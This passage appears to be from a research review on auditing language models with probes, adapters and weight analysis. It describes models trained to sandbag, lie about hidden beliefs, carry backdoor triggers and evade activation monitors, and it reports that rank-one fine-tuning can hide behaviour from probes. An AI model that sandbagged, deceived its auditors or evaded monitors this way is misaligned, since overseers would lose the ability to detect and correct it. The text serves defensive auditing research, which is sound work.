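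Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads. Adding the direction to the activations at a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the probe reads something the model uses to answer. It doesn't show that the model needs this direction, and a test that removed the direction was inconclusive.

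### Hidden or removed?

Developers sometimes train a model to lose dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. They then need to know whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped stating it. Dingeto applied an unlearning method called RMU, which pushes the activations on an unwanted subject away from their normal values, to Gemma-2-9B, using questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The recognition probe's accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the baseline of 0.35 for questions the model could never answer. For versions of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had unlearned with two different methods, accuracy fell to 0.36 and 0.38, again with a baseline of 0.35. For zephyr-7b-beta, it fell only to 0.46 and 0.51.

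The contrast with the sandbagging models is large, and it could be useful to a developer who wants to check an unlearning method. But a low probe reading is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high reading is that it was hidden. RMU acts directly on activations, so a probe of those activations would probably fail even if the knowledge survived elsewhere. Dingeto cites several studies in which a little further fine-tuning restored much of what a model had supposedly unlearned, and claims only that prompts, passwords and triggers can't recover the knowledge. The weights may therefore still contain much of the information that the probe can no longer read.

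Recognition can also fall for subjects that nobody meant to remove. When Dingeto made a model unlearn only cybersecurity, accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell to 0.34, but it also fell from 0.91 to 0.68 in biology and from 0.76 to 0.51 in chemistry. Biology and chemistry were still readable, as the paper says, but chemistry lost about half of its margin over guessing.

### Catching concealment in practice

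An auditor has to distinguish wrong answers that conceal what the model knows from honest failures, which is harder than picking the right option. For the LoRA-trained sandbagger, the gap score separated the two with an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.65 for a detector that used only the model's outputs, such as the model's confidence in each answer.

The figure is probably lower than the accuracy of 0.85 because flagging concealment requires the probe to rank gaps from different questions, while picking an option only requires it to rank four scores from the same question. Some option always scores highest, even when the model has not learned the answer, so a wrong answer that conceals nothing usually leaves a gap too.

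The probe's AUC was higher on the password-locked and circuit-broken models, at 0.89 and 0.85, but the output-only detector did about as well (0.85 and 0.86). Both models gave their wrong answers with low confidence, which is easy to detect from their outputs. Combining the two detectors raised the AUC to 0.93 and 0.90. The probe should add most when a concealing model gives wrong answers with high confidence. In a test where Gemma followed an instruction to answer wrongly, the output-only detector's AUC fell from 0.99 on the least confident wrong answers to 0.68 on the most confident, while the probe's stayed near 0.95.

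Errors in the test questions may make the detector look worse than it is. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) estimate in *Did you lie?* that roughly a third of the questions in WMDP, the weapons test used for the two outside models, may have wrong or ambiguous answer labels. If a label is wrong, a model that knows the right answer is counted as not knowing it, and a large gap on that question is then counted as a false alarm.

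The gap score requires the model's base checkpoint because its direction comes from that checkpoint. An auditor with the base checkpoint can also give both models the same test and see directly that the fine-tuned one does worse. The probe adds evidence on whether the ability is hidden or gone. The method also requires a list of candidate answers. For open questions, Dingeto drew the candidates partly from the model's answers under conditions that bring out its real ability, and the AUC was 0.78. An auditor who could already bring out that ability would need the probe less.

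A more realistic exercise shows how much harder an audit is when the auditors don't know what to look for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five fine-tuned models, two of which were sandbaggers based on Llama-3.3-70B, and another team tried to identify the sandbaggers. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagger on many of the tests, but they also flagged harmless models that the first team had given odd habits. The auditors relied mainly on the models' written answers. They classified only one of the five models correctly and mistook all three harmless ones for sandbaggers.

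In a second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on one correct worked example from a test restored the sandbaggers' full performance on that test, which is strong evidence that they still had the ability. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. The exercise had too few models, and only one team of auditors, to establish a general detection rate, but it suggests that removing sandbagging may be easier than proving that a model is doing it.

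### Does the model believe it is lying?

The recognition test requires only that the knowledge remains in the model. A general lie detector also depends on what the model believes, because a lie is usually taken to be a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green might have come to believe it, or might produce the sentence automatically. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If they don't hold those beliefs, a probe that detects no lie may be right.

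Success on a model organism can also be misleading. In 2024, Anthropic built near-perfect probes for its sleeper agents that predicted misbehaviour from activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. But the signal was so strong that the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953. Anthropic warned that the way it had planted the misbehaviour might have produced this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not have it.

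Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 model organisms whose beliefs they could check. Each is one of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuned to have one of seven hidden behaviours. One organism assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately makes mistakes on mathematics questions asked in English. Both Qwen models reason in writing before they answer, and the researchers kept only answers in which this reasoning showed the hidden belief.

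The models had learned from examples of such reasoning, so they might only have been imitating it. The researchers therefore tested whether some of the beliefs carried over to new tasks, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The older Qwen version acted on its trained gender in 60% of cases, and the newer one in 78%. The models that sandbagged on mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions.

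The researchers then compared four lie detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations as the model answers that follow-up question | 0.81 | 0.65 |
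| Unrelated questions | Output probabilities on 50 other follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Language-model judge | Written reasoning and answer | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 |

Cooney and colleagues trained both probes afresh for every model organism, so outdated probes don't explain the drop. Part of the Apollo probe's failure comes from its threshold. Its AUC on the trained lies was still 0.75, but the threshold, set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, hardly separated lies from honest answers. The probe also did no better than chance when the researchers put the gender secret in a prompt instead of training it into the model. This suggests that the probe is bad at detecting that kind of lie, whether prompted or trained.

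The "Did you lie?" probe, by contrast, had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when the gender secret was in a prompt, so its lower accuracy on the trained version probably comes from the fine-tuning. This is the best evidence among these studies that training a model to conceal something can make a lie harder to read internally, even when the training doesn't target a probe. But fine-tuning may instead have made the denial so routine that the model no longer represents it as a lie, although it still has the belief. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and either would leave an auditor with a weaker detector.

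The judge's high score is partly due to how the researchers chose the test cases. They kept only answers whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, and the judge reads that reasoning. This is hard to avoid, because researchers can't show that a model is lying without some way to tell what it believes, so their test sets leave out any lie that nobody can yet detect. If a model reasoned without writing its thoughts down, its lies would be harder for the judge to detect, and perhaps for the probes too.

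These results don't contradict Dingeto's. The recognition test identifies which of a few options a model knows to be correct, usually about facts it learned long before the fine-tuning. The lie detectors test whether the model is being honest about itself, and apply one threshold to very different messages. Probes may be better at the narrower task. A good way to check would be to run the recognition test on the 27-billion-parameter models that sandbag on mathematics, whose reasoning shows that they intend to answer incorrectly.

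Across 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to detect prompted lies better in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues have no comparable evidence for trained lies. They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful as one of several tools in an audit.

### Training aimed at the monitor

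None of the sandbagging or lying models discussed so far were trained against a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* showed, using frozen probes, that when training involves a probe, the probe's score can stop reflecting the behaviour, even if the training is meant to improve safety. Other researchers have fine-tuned models to evade internal monitors in order to test how far the monitors can be trusted.

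Gupta and Jenner (2025), in *RL-Obfuscation*, found that models of 7 to 14 billion parameters could learn to evade some monitors, including one fitted afterwards. Monitors that used the highest token score, or learned which tokens to weight most heavily, remained effective. The paper mentions low-rank training only for a preparatory step. McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Chameleons*, report that models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, trained at an unstated rank, became harder to detect, even by monitors fitted afterwards, though combinations of several probes and some more complex designs resisted better. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone*, found that a rank-one adapter was enough for models of 8 to 70 billion parameters to evade monitors, whereas untrained models showed only a weak tendency to evade and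 were still detected.

So rank-1 fine-tuning can be enough to hide behaviour from a monitor, and fitting a new monitor afterwards doesn't always restore detection. However, the researchers in all three studies trained their models to evade monitors, and none of the studies shows a model learning to do this without such training. Some monitors held up, which is some evidence that they are robust, but a different attempt might have succeeded against them.

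Dingeto's test has the same weakness. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA to sandbag kept its underlying ability, but the probe's accuracy on its concealed answers fell to the baseline for unknown questions. Dingeto earlier reported that a frozen probe from the base checkpoint could still read such a model, but has retracted the claim. The probe's reported accuracy of 0.68 came from testing it on questions also used to fit it. On separate questions, its accuracy was 0.37, no better than the baseline.

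The sandbagger chose the correct option 11% of the time, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must have been using the right answers somewhere in order to avoid them. A sandbagger could instead score at chance, which would leave no such clue in its behaviour.

This result limits what an auditor can learn from the recognition test. If the probe recovers the correct answer well above the baseline, the model probably has the knowledge, whatever it writes. If the probe does no better than the baseline, the model may never have had the knowledge, may have lost it through unlearning, or may have been fine-tuned in a way that hides it from the probe. A developer who ran the unlearning can usually rule out the last possibility, but an auditor can't if a stranger fine-tuned the model.

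## Can low-rank training make a behaviour easier to detect?

The models in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* stayed readable to activation monitors as a side effect of safety training. A developer can also train for readability directly, with an update that separates good and bad cases along w while leaving the model's answers mostly unchanged.

### Training the adapter and the probe together

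Language models sometimes invent names, dates and references, which is called hallucination. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag these inventions token by token as a model writes. They had five open-weight models write long answers to factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4 then looked up the names, dates and citations on the web and marked each as supported or not. These labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50, and when the researchers planted errors in correct text, Claude found 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the correct details.

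The simpler detector is a linear probe that reads the residual stream about 95% of the way through the layers. For the stronger one, Obeso and colleagues added LoRA adapters to the layers before the probe and trained adapters and probe at once, to minimise

loss = (1 − λ) × probe error + λ × penalty

The probe error falls when invented details score high and everything else scores low. Training can reduce it by changing the probe's weights or the activations that the probe reads. The penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets its weight. The penalty is either the model's error in predicting ordinary text or its drift from the original model's next-token probabilities.

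Often only part of an invented detail is wrong. In "born in 2002", the mistake may be only in the last digits. Late in training, the probe error therefore depends mostly on the highest-scoring token in each labelled detail, so the probe doesn't have to give "born in" a high score.

The adapters improved detection on long factual answers (LongFact), and also on medical answers (HealthBench) and mathematics problems (MATH), neither of which was in the training data. The table gives AUC, with recall at 10% false positives in brackets.

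| Test | Model | Probe alone | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.854 (59%) | 0.894 (68%) |
| LongFact | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.867 (65%) | 0.905 (72%) |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.856 (58%) | 0.896 (68%) |
| HealthBench | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.873 (65%) | 0.906 (71%) |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.845 (57%) | 0.885 (69%) |
| MATH | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.864 (69%) | 0.875 (65%) |

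These adapters had only a very light penalty (λ = 0.01), and they made the model worse. When GPT-4.1 compared answers from the adapted and original 8-billion-parameter models, it chose the adapted model's answer only 34% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 67.4%.

A heavier penalty on drift prevented this loss of quality. With λ at 0.5, the adapted model won 53% of the comparisons and scored 71.2% on MMLU. Its AUC on LongFact was 0.890, which preserved nine-tenths of the gain over the probe alone. For this behaviour, then, a developer can keep the model close to the original and lose little detection performance.

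Some lightly penalised adapters also seemed to change how the model hallucinates. When asked for evidence that collagen helps knee arthritis, the original 8-billion-parameter model listed studies with full references. The adapted model also named studies, but then wrote that it couldn't find them. Obeso and colleagues call such examples anecdotal and saw them only when the probe read the last layer. The change may be welcome, but it means that training for detection can alter the behaviour the monitor is supposed to measure.

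Obeso and colleagues scored the detectors on text that the original models had written, so the gain can't come from the adapted model making more obvious mistakes. The adapters must have turned information already in the earlier layers into a form that a linear probe can use. It is less clear what that information is. Detectors trained on one model also worked on text written by the others, with an AUC typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUC on the first model's text. They probably respond to how doubtful a claim looks rather than whether the model that wrote it was guessing. The difference hardly matters for detecting hallucinations, but a deception monitor has to detect what the writer of the text believed, and an adapter could improve general fact-checking without helping with that.

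The detectors aren't yet accurate enough to act on automatically. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B stopped and declined to answer whenever a detector scored a token above 0.5. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 28% to 50%, but it attempted only 19% of questions instead of 76%. Overall, it gave about 10 correct answers per hundred questions instead of 21.

Training the adapter costs much less than labelling the data. For the smaller model, training took under two hours on one graphics processor. Labelling cost about $0.70 per long answer, or roughly $15,000 for the about 22,000 long answers in the training data.

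### Rewarding a model for lying detectably

An informal experiment on the forum LessWrong, *Inverting the Most Forbidden Technique*, applied a similar idea to deception. The title inverts Mowshowitz's rule against training on a model's internals, because the training here is meant to make lies easier to detect. The experimenter first fitted a linear probe to Llama-3.1-8B's answers in role-playing scenarios that give the model a reason to lie. The experimenter then froze the probe and trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter on the same examples to reduce the probe's errors, so that deceptive answers would score higher and honest ones lower. The training also needed a drift penalty, because without one the model soon stopped producing coherent text.

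Detection improved on role-playing examples held back from training, but got worse where the model had lied for other reasons:

| Dataset | How the lies arise | Probe before fine-tuning | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplaying (held-back part) | A character has a reason to lie | Good | Better |
| RepE | An instruction tells the model to be dishonest about simple facts | Good | Worse |
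| AI Liar | One of two similar prompts gives a reason to lie | Fairly good | Worse |
| Insider trading (two sets) | The model makes an illegal trade under pressure, then reports to its manager | Not useful | No useful detection to lose |

The held-back result rules out simple memorisation, since the adapter never saw those examples. But it doesn't show that the model now represents lying more clearly. Suppose deceptive answers in the role-playing scenarios tend to be more evasive in tone than the honest ones. An adapter that amplifies evasive tone would separate the held-back examples just as well as one that amplifies lying, because those examples come from the same scenarios. It wouldn't help detect a direct false statement about the largest animal in the world.

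The experimenter put the odds at five to one that the adapter had amplified an accidental feature of this kind, rather than a real sign of one type of deception that is rare in the other datasets. Either way, a monitor built on this model would miss more lies of other types than the original did. Probes without an adapter have a similar problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that the make-up of the training data affects how well a probe separates lying from features correlated with it.

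Reducing the rank from 64 to 32 kept the improvement on role-playing and recovered some of the accuracy on the other datasets, though accuracy there never returned to its starting level. This rare comparison of ranks for a deception probe suggests that a smaller adapter is less able to learn the peculiarities of a small dataset. But the experiment covers one model, and the experimenter describes it mainly as a way of learning the techniques. Fine-tuning with a probe fitted to RepE instead gave similar or slightly worse results.

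Obeso and colleagues' gains carried over to new material, perhaps because they trained on some 25,000 answers about many subjects. They also trained the probe and the adapter together. Either difference could explain the contrast with the deception experiment, which nobody has yet repeated with a large and varied set of lies. Such a set would be harder to build, because a web search can show that a citation is invented but not that a model meant to deceive.

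### Training a model to report what it has learned

An auditor could also ask a model whether it has any hidden habits, but models not trained for this answer badly. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden objectives and training to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and to a version with a known secret objective, and concluded that simple self-reports would often be too error-prone for real audits. Models are also poor at reporting their own hallucinations. When Obeso and colleagues asked models whether particular sentences in their long answers contained invented content, the AUC was between 0.58 and 0.68, and training the models with LoRA to answer this question helped only slightly.

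Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, had more success with a different question, whether training one LoRA adapter could make many fine-tuned versions of a model describe what their fine-tuning had taught them. They began with hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, each with its own small adapter and a behaviour the researchers chose. One copy always recommends the cheapest house, another plays down fire risks, and another introduces mistakes when asked to correct spelling.

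Write Δᵢ for the adapter that gives copy i its behaviour, and A for the introspection adapter. At each training step, the researchers load both onto the base model, ask a general question such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, and adjust A to reduce

loss = −log p(correct description | question, base + Δᵢ + A)

Training changes only A, and the same A has to work with every copy. The questions are general and the correct description differs from copy to copy, so A has to make the answer depend on Δᵢ rather than learn a single answer.

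This first stage leaves the adapter prone to inventing behaviours, so Shenoy and colleagues added a second stage. They collected reports from copies they had held back, had a language model grade each from 1 to 10, and used DPO to favour accurate reports over inaccurate ones. An auditor can then attach the adapter to a new fine-tune of the same base model, ask the questions and remove it. Side effects on the model's ordinary answers matter less than for a monitor, because the adapter isn't attached when users talk to the model.

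The researchers tested the method on models that differed from the training copies in both their behaviour and how they had acquired it:

| Models tested | What they hide | Result with the introspection adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 56 models from the AuditBench benchmark | One of 14 behaviours, with training not to confess | An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 59% of runs, against 53% with the next-best tool |
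| Nine models that take requests in cipher | They answer harmful requests if both sides use the cipher | Correct in 58% of runs, and at least once for seven models |
| One model trained to exploit a reward model | 52 habits that serve this aim | It admitted 16 habits, against 2 without the adapter |

The success criteria were generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses about each AuditBench model and needed only one to be correct. For the cipher models, five guesses were allowed per run. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, but an auditor who doesn't know the answer would still have to tell the correct descriptions from the wrong ones. For the model trained to exploit a reward model, the descriptions never included that aim, though they included many of the habits that followed from it.

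Shenoy and colleagues also tried the two sandbagging models from the exercise in which human auditors had done so badly. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of the answers claimed some form of sandbagging. For AuditBench models that don't sandbag, the figure was 15.8%. Suppose that one fine-tuned model in 20 sandbags and an auditor asks a randomly chosen one a single question. If the answer claims sandbagging, the chance that the model really does it is

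(0.05 × 0.330) / (0.05 × 0.330 + 0.95 × 0.158) ≈ 0.10

Asking more questions would help, though a model may repeat the same false claim. Most of the details in the answers were also wrong. The answers tended to describe a model that underperforms unless it receives a password, which is how the sandbaggers in the training set behave but not how these two models behave. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless fine-tunes of the same base model for comparison, and they acknowledge that the adapter may have responded to some other feature that the two models share with the sandbaggers in training.

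### False confessions

Shenoy and colleagues name false reports as a major limitation. When the adapter is applied to the base model, which has none of the planted behaviours, it often describes behaviours from its training set, and these reports can sound as specific as true ones. The choice of training copies also affects what the adapter tends to report. In one comparison, including harmless role-play among the training categories lowered the average rate of correct reports on a group of misaligned AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the adapter towards harmless answers.

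*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested introspection adapters on seven hidden behaviours and a control. Success rates ranged from near-perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model had acquired it. As an alternative, the paper trained a separate reporting adapter for each model on that model's own fine-tuning data, which roughly halved the rate of false reports. A developer could use this method to check a model before release, but an auditor who downloads someone else's model will seldom have the data. *WaXup* (2026) instead tries to make a general adapter more robust by averaging the weights of models with different behaviours to create extra training examples.

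The true reports seem to draw on information already in the model. In Qwen3-14B, a rank-one adapter at a single layer did 69% as well as a rank-16 adapter across all layers. Even adding one fixed vector at one layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A single vector can't contain descriptions of hundreds of behaviours, so the model must supply most of the content. Shenoy and colleagues suggest that the adapter brings out an ability the model already has, though they don't claim this is introspection in the strict sense.

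Training on descriptions can also teach a model more than imitation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues trained models to explain the predictions of similar models. The trained models' explanations often fitted their own behaviour better than that of the models they were meant to describe. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's behaviour.

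An introspection adapter works best on behaviours added after the checkpoint it was trained on. When Shenoy and colleagues added two AuditBench behaviours afterwards, the adapters reported them in 22% and 26% of answers. When the behaviours were already in the base model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%. Direct questions without an adapter had produced no correct reports, so the adapters hadn't learned to ignore these behaviours entirely. But an auditor who starts from somebody else's checkpoint would have a weaker signal of the behaviours already in it.

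### Keeping a signal visible under attack

An auditor chooses the questions for an introspection adapter, but a deployed monitor has to handle whatever users send, including text designed to mislead it. In 2024, Bailey and colleagues proposed a defence that freezes the probe and trains the model so that the probe can still detect harmful activity under attack. A September 2026 case study examined two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, each with one rank-64 adapter trained this way.

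In both models, the adapter's output was much more closely aligned with the probes' directions than expected by chance. Removing the aligned part lowered the probes' scores, so the adapters contributed to the signal the probes detected. Stronger attacks still weakened that signal, and the strongest got harmful answers past the probes. An adapter whose output is perfectly aligned with a probe still adds little to the score when v·x is small, because the input then barely activates the adapter.

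The case study used one adapter for each model size and only 20 harmful prompts, so it can't show how common this pattern is. It also had no comparison adapters trained without attacks, so it can't show whether the defence caused the alignment.

### Testing on what the training left out

The most informative test of any of these adapters uses a different kind of material from the training data. In experiments with Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of behaviour categories in training from one to seven, and correct reports on new behaviours from the same categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, correct reports rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. A developer who saw only the first set of figures would greatly overestimate how well the adapter would work on an unfamiliar model.

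A new dataset also needs harmless examples that closely resemble the harmful ones. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) tested probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a model reads. The probes' median AUC was 0.99 on a standard test but 0.87 when each attack was compared with a clean version of the same conversation. Adding matched clean examples to the training data raised it to 0.98, at least in applications included in that data. The researchers also trained probes on two applications, such as banking and Slack, and tested them on two others. Similarly, an adapter meant to expose lies could be trained on role-playing and tested on insider trading, with honest answers to nearly identical prompts as the comparison.

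Finally, the test needs to include new fine-tunes, some of them harmless. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026), a probe separated a sandbagging adapter from the base model with an AUC of 1.000. It also flagged at least 99% of the examples from each of two harmless adapters, so it was detecting the presence of an adapter rather than sandbagging. Fitting the probe against a matched harmless adapter kept false positives at or below 1.5% on adapters from the same training run. On three new pairs of adapters, trained with different random seeds, its AUC was 0.16, 0.13 and 0.49, which is much worse than guessing for the first two and no better for the third. Obeso and colleagues tested their detectors on new subjects and on text from other models, but not on further fine-tunes of the monitored model. A company that lets customers fine-tune its model would need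 to run that test before relying on such a detector.

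## Can the update itself be detected?

The sandbagging probe that flagged harmless adapters was a poor monitor, but it did detect the measurable differences that fine-tuning leaves between a model and its base checkpoint. An auditor can study those differences directly, without first deciding which behaviour to look for. They may appear in the weights, in the activity inside the adapter, or in how the model's activations have shifted.

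### Reading the weight difference

An auditor who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other:

ΔW = W' − W

If someone merged a LoRA adapter into the model, this recovers the correction (α/r)BA, apart from rounding. Merging therefore hides an adapter only from people who lack the base checkpoint. A standard procedure, singular value decomposition, then splits the difference into rank-one pieces, each with a strength σ (its singular value), an output direction u and an input direction v:

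ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) argue that the strongest pieces of the weight update correspond to the behaviours that fine-tuning added, so their output directions can serve as ready-made probes.

The method takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of the two matrices per layer that write to the residual stream, or 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model. As messages pass through the model, the monitor records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction. It flags a message that falls outside the range seen so far, then widens the range to include it, so it needs no labelled data.

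The false-positive rate falls as messages accumulate. If n harmless messages arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new maximum on a given direction is 1/n, and the chance of a new minimum is the same. With t directions, the rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, the bound is 26% after 10,000 messages and 0.26% after a million.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on models that comply with harmful requests when a hidden trigger appears in the prompt. For four of five LoRA models, the monitor flagged every exchange that contained the trigger, with false positives below 0.5% on ordinary conversations. For the fifth, it flagged only 67%. They attribute the lower rate to that model's trigger words, which included "OpenAI" and so also appeared in ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better when they used other words. On fully fine-tuned models,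 it flagged between 93% and 100% of exchanges that contained the trigger.

Examining the weight difference has the greatest advantage over activation-based methods when the bad cases are rare. In one model, the main directions of variation in the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 triggered prompts, but not when it contained 10. Probes built from contrasting sentences separated harmful from harmless requests but did not cleanly separate triggered from untriggered ones. A single direction from the weight difference did separate them, and it required no triggered examples.

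The method also works on some unlearned models. It flagged 91% of exchanges about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of those on harmful subjects in a circuit-broken model. In a model unlearned with RMU, it flagged only 36%. But Zhong and Raghunathan recovered 77% of that model's original score on dangerous biology questions by steering it along the same kind of direction. The knowledge had survived in the weights, which Dingeto suspected could happen even when a probe can no longer read it.

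An auditor can also use the directions without suspecting anything in particular. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme conversations for each direction. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions connected with emoji, while the other two had one and two. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the others. Political material made up 2% to 4% of the training data of one model, OLMo, but no direction reflected it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that the data may not have changed the model's behaviour. If so, the method reveals what a model learned, not everything in its training data.

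The monitor cannot catch a trigger that nobody uses, because the trigger never appears in the traffic. It may also miss the second use of a trigger that it flagged the first time, because it widens its range after each alarm. An adapter attached only to the attention block's query and value matrices leaves both of the monitored matrices unchanged, so the method as described would have no weight change to analyse.

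### Sorting adapters without running them

Public repositories hold many adapters, and running each one on test prompts takes time. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) instead classify an adapter from 20 numbers. They compute five statistics for the update to each of four attention matrices at one layer: its largest singular value, its overall size, the largest singular value's share of the total, how even the singular values are, and how heavy-tailed the individual entries are.

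The idea is that a hidden trigger teaches the model a simple rule, so one piece of the update should dominate. An update with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has 80% of its total in the strongest piece, while one with 4, 3 and 3 has 40%. For each of three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 400 harmless adapters and 100 with triggers. Each regression then correctly classified all 100 new adapters for its model, 50 harmless and 50 with triggers.

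The test is fairly small for judging whether the detector could screen a repository. With no false alarms among 50 harmless adapters, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, which would mean 600 false alarms in a collection of 10,000. The researchers also ran the detector on the layer where they had applied LoRA, whereas most public adapters change many layers. They also assume an attacker who does not adapt to the detector.

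Layer mattered more than rank. The researchers combined four measures of separation between the two kinds of adapter into a single score from 0 to 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. At layer 21, it was 0.61 for rank 8 and 0.75 for rank 32. The most informative statistic was different in each model family.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) gives more reason for caution. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the variation in update size between matrices separated clean adapters from those with a hidden trigger with an AUC of 1.000. On the 7-billion-parameter version the AUC was 0.65, because the random seed affected the weights more than the trigger did. That comparison had only four clean adapters, but no similar statistic exceeded 0.70.

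Lelle also varied the rank of the adapters for the smaller model. The AUC was 1.000 at ranks 8, 16 and 32, but the threshold set at rank 16 caught no triggered adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Frozen probes fail in the same way after a common shift, which preserves the ranking of their scores but makes the old threshold wrong. The problem is easy to fix here because an adapter's configuration file normally states its rank, so the auditor can keep a threshold for each rank. A detector that tested the adapters' outputs did not need a new threshold when Lelle moved it to the larger model.

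### Activity inside the adapter

When a detector classifies a whole adapter, a false alarm means throwing away something useful. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the adapter and screens the prompts, using the r numbers that the adapter's matrix A passes to matrix B. At rank 1, this is the single number v·x.

When a prompt contains a hidden trigger, the adapter should respond very strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest. For each matrix with an adapter attached, LoRAScan finds the largest response M among the prompt's tokens and the average response m, and computes

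spike = M × log(1 + M/m)

Suppose nine tokens have a response of 1 and one has a response of 10. Then M is 10, m is 1.9 and the spike score is about 18. If all ten tokens had a response of 10, the score would be only about 7, because no token would stand out.

Before using an adapter, the operator runs 40 ordinary prompts through the model and measures how much each matrix's spike score varies. LoRAScan keeps the 5% of matrices with the least variation, since an unusual value is easiest to notice there. It rescales their scores to a common unit and averages them. If a new prompt's average is far above the normal range, LoRAScan rejects the prompt before the model writes anything.

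Obidov and colleagues tested LoRAScan on 75 adapters with hidden triggers, across five chat models. It rejected 98.5% of 12,475 prompts with a trigger and wrongly rejected 3.4% of an equal number of clean prompts. The detection rate depended heavily on which matrices it monitored, falling to 81% when it monitored all of them and to 55% when it monitored a random 5%. Reading the output of B instead of A lowered the detection rate to 92.3%. The check takes about 30 milliseconds per prompt.

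LoRAScan's main weakness is its false-positive rate, which was about 34 times the one in a thousand that the threshold would have produced if clean scores followed a bell curve. If one message in 10,000 contains a trigger, there would be about 340 false alarms for every attack. All 75 adapters had planted triggers, so the test doesn't show how LoRAScan treats a harmless specialised adapter. An adapter for medical notes, for example, might respond strongly to drug names, which would rarely appear in 40 general prompts.

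LoRAScan needs A and B as separate matrices. An auditor with a merged model and its base checkpoint could split the weight difference into two thin matrices, but many pairs have the same product, so the recovered pair may not be the original. Obidov and colleagues did not test whether spikes remain visible in a recovered pair.

### Traces on unrelated text

A change in activations is often easier to interpret than a change in weights, because an auditor can turn it into words. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 passages of ordinary web text, unrelated to the fine-tuning, through a base model and its fine-tuned version. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the passages.

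The difference usually contained the subject of the fine-tuning. When the researchers inserted it into a short prompt, between 20% and 80% of the model's 20 most likely next words were relevant to that subject. They also added a scaled-up copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. A model trained to love cats, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, wrote about a cosy cat coffee. A model trained on false facts about baking produced something like a baking manual.

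To test this without relying on their own judgement, the researchers gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which could also send each model five prompts. The agent identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but no activation differences. Details were harder to identify, and the agent with the activation differences earned one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models.

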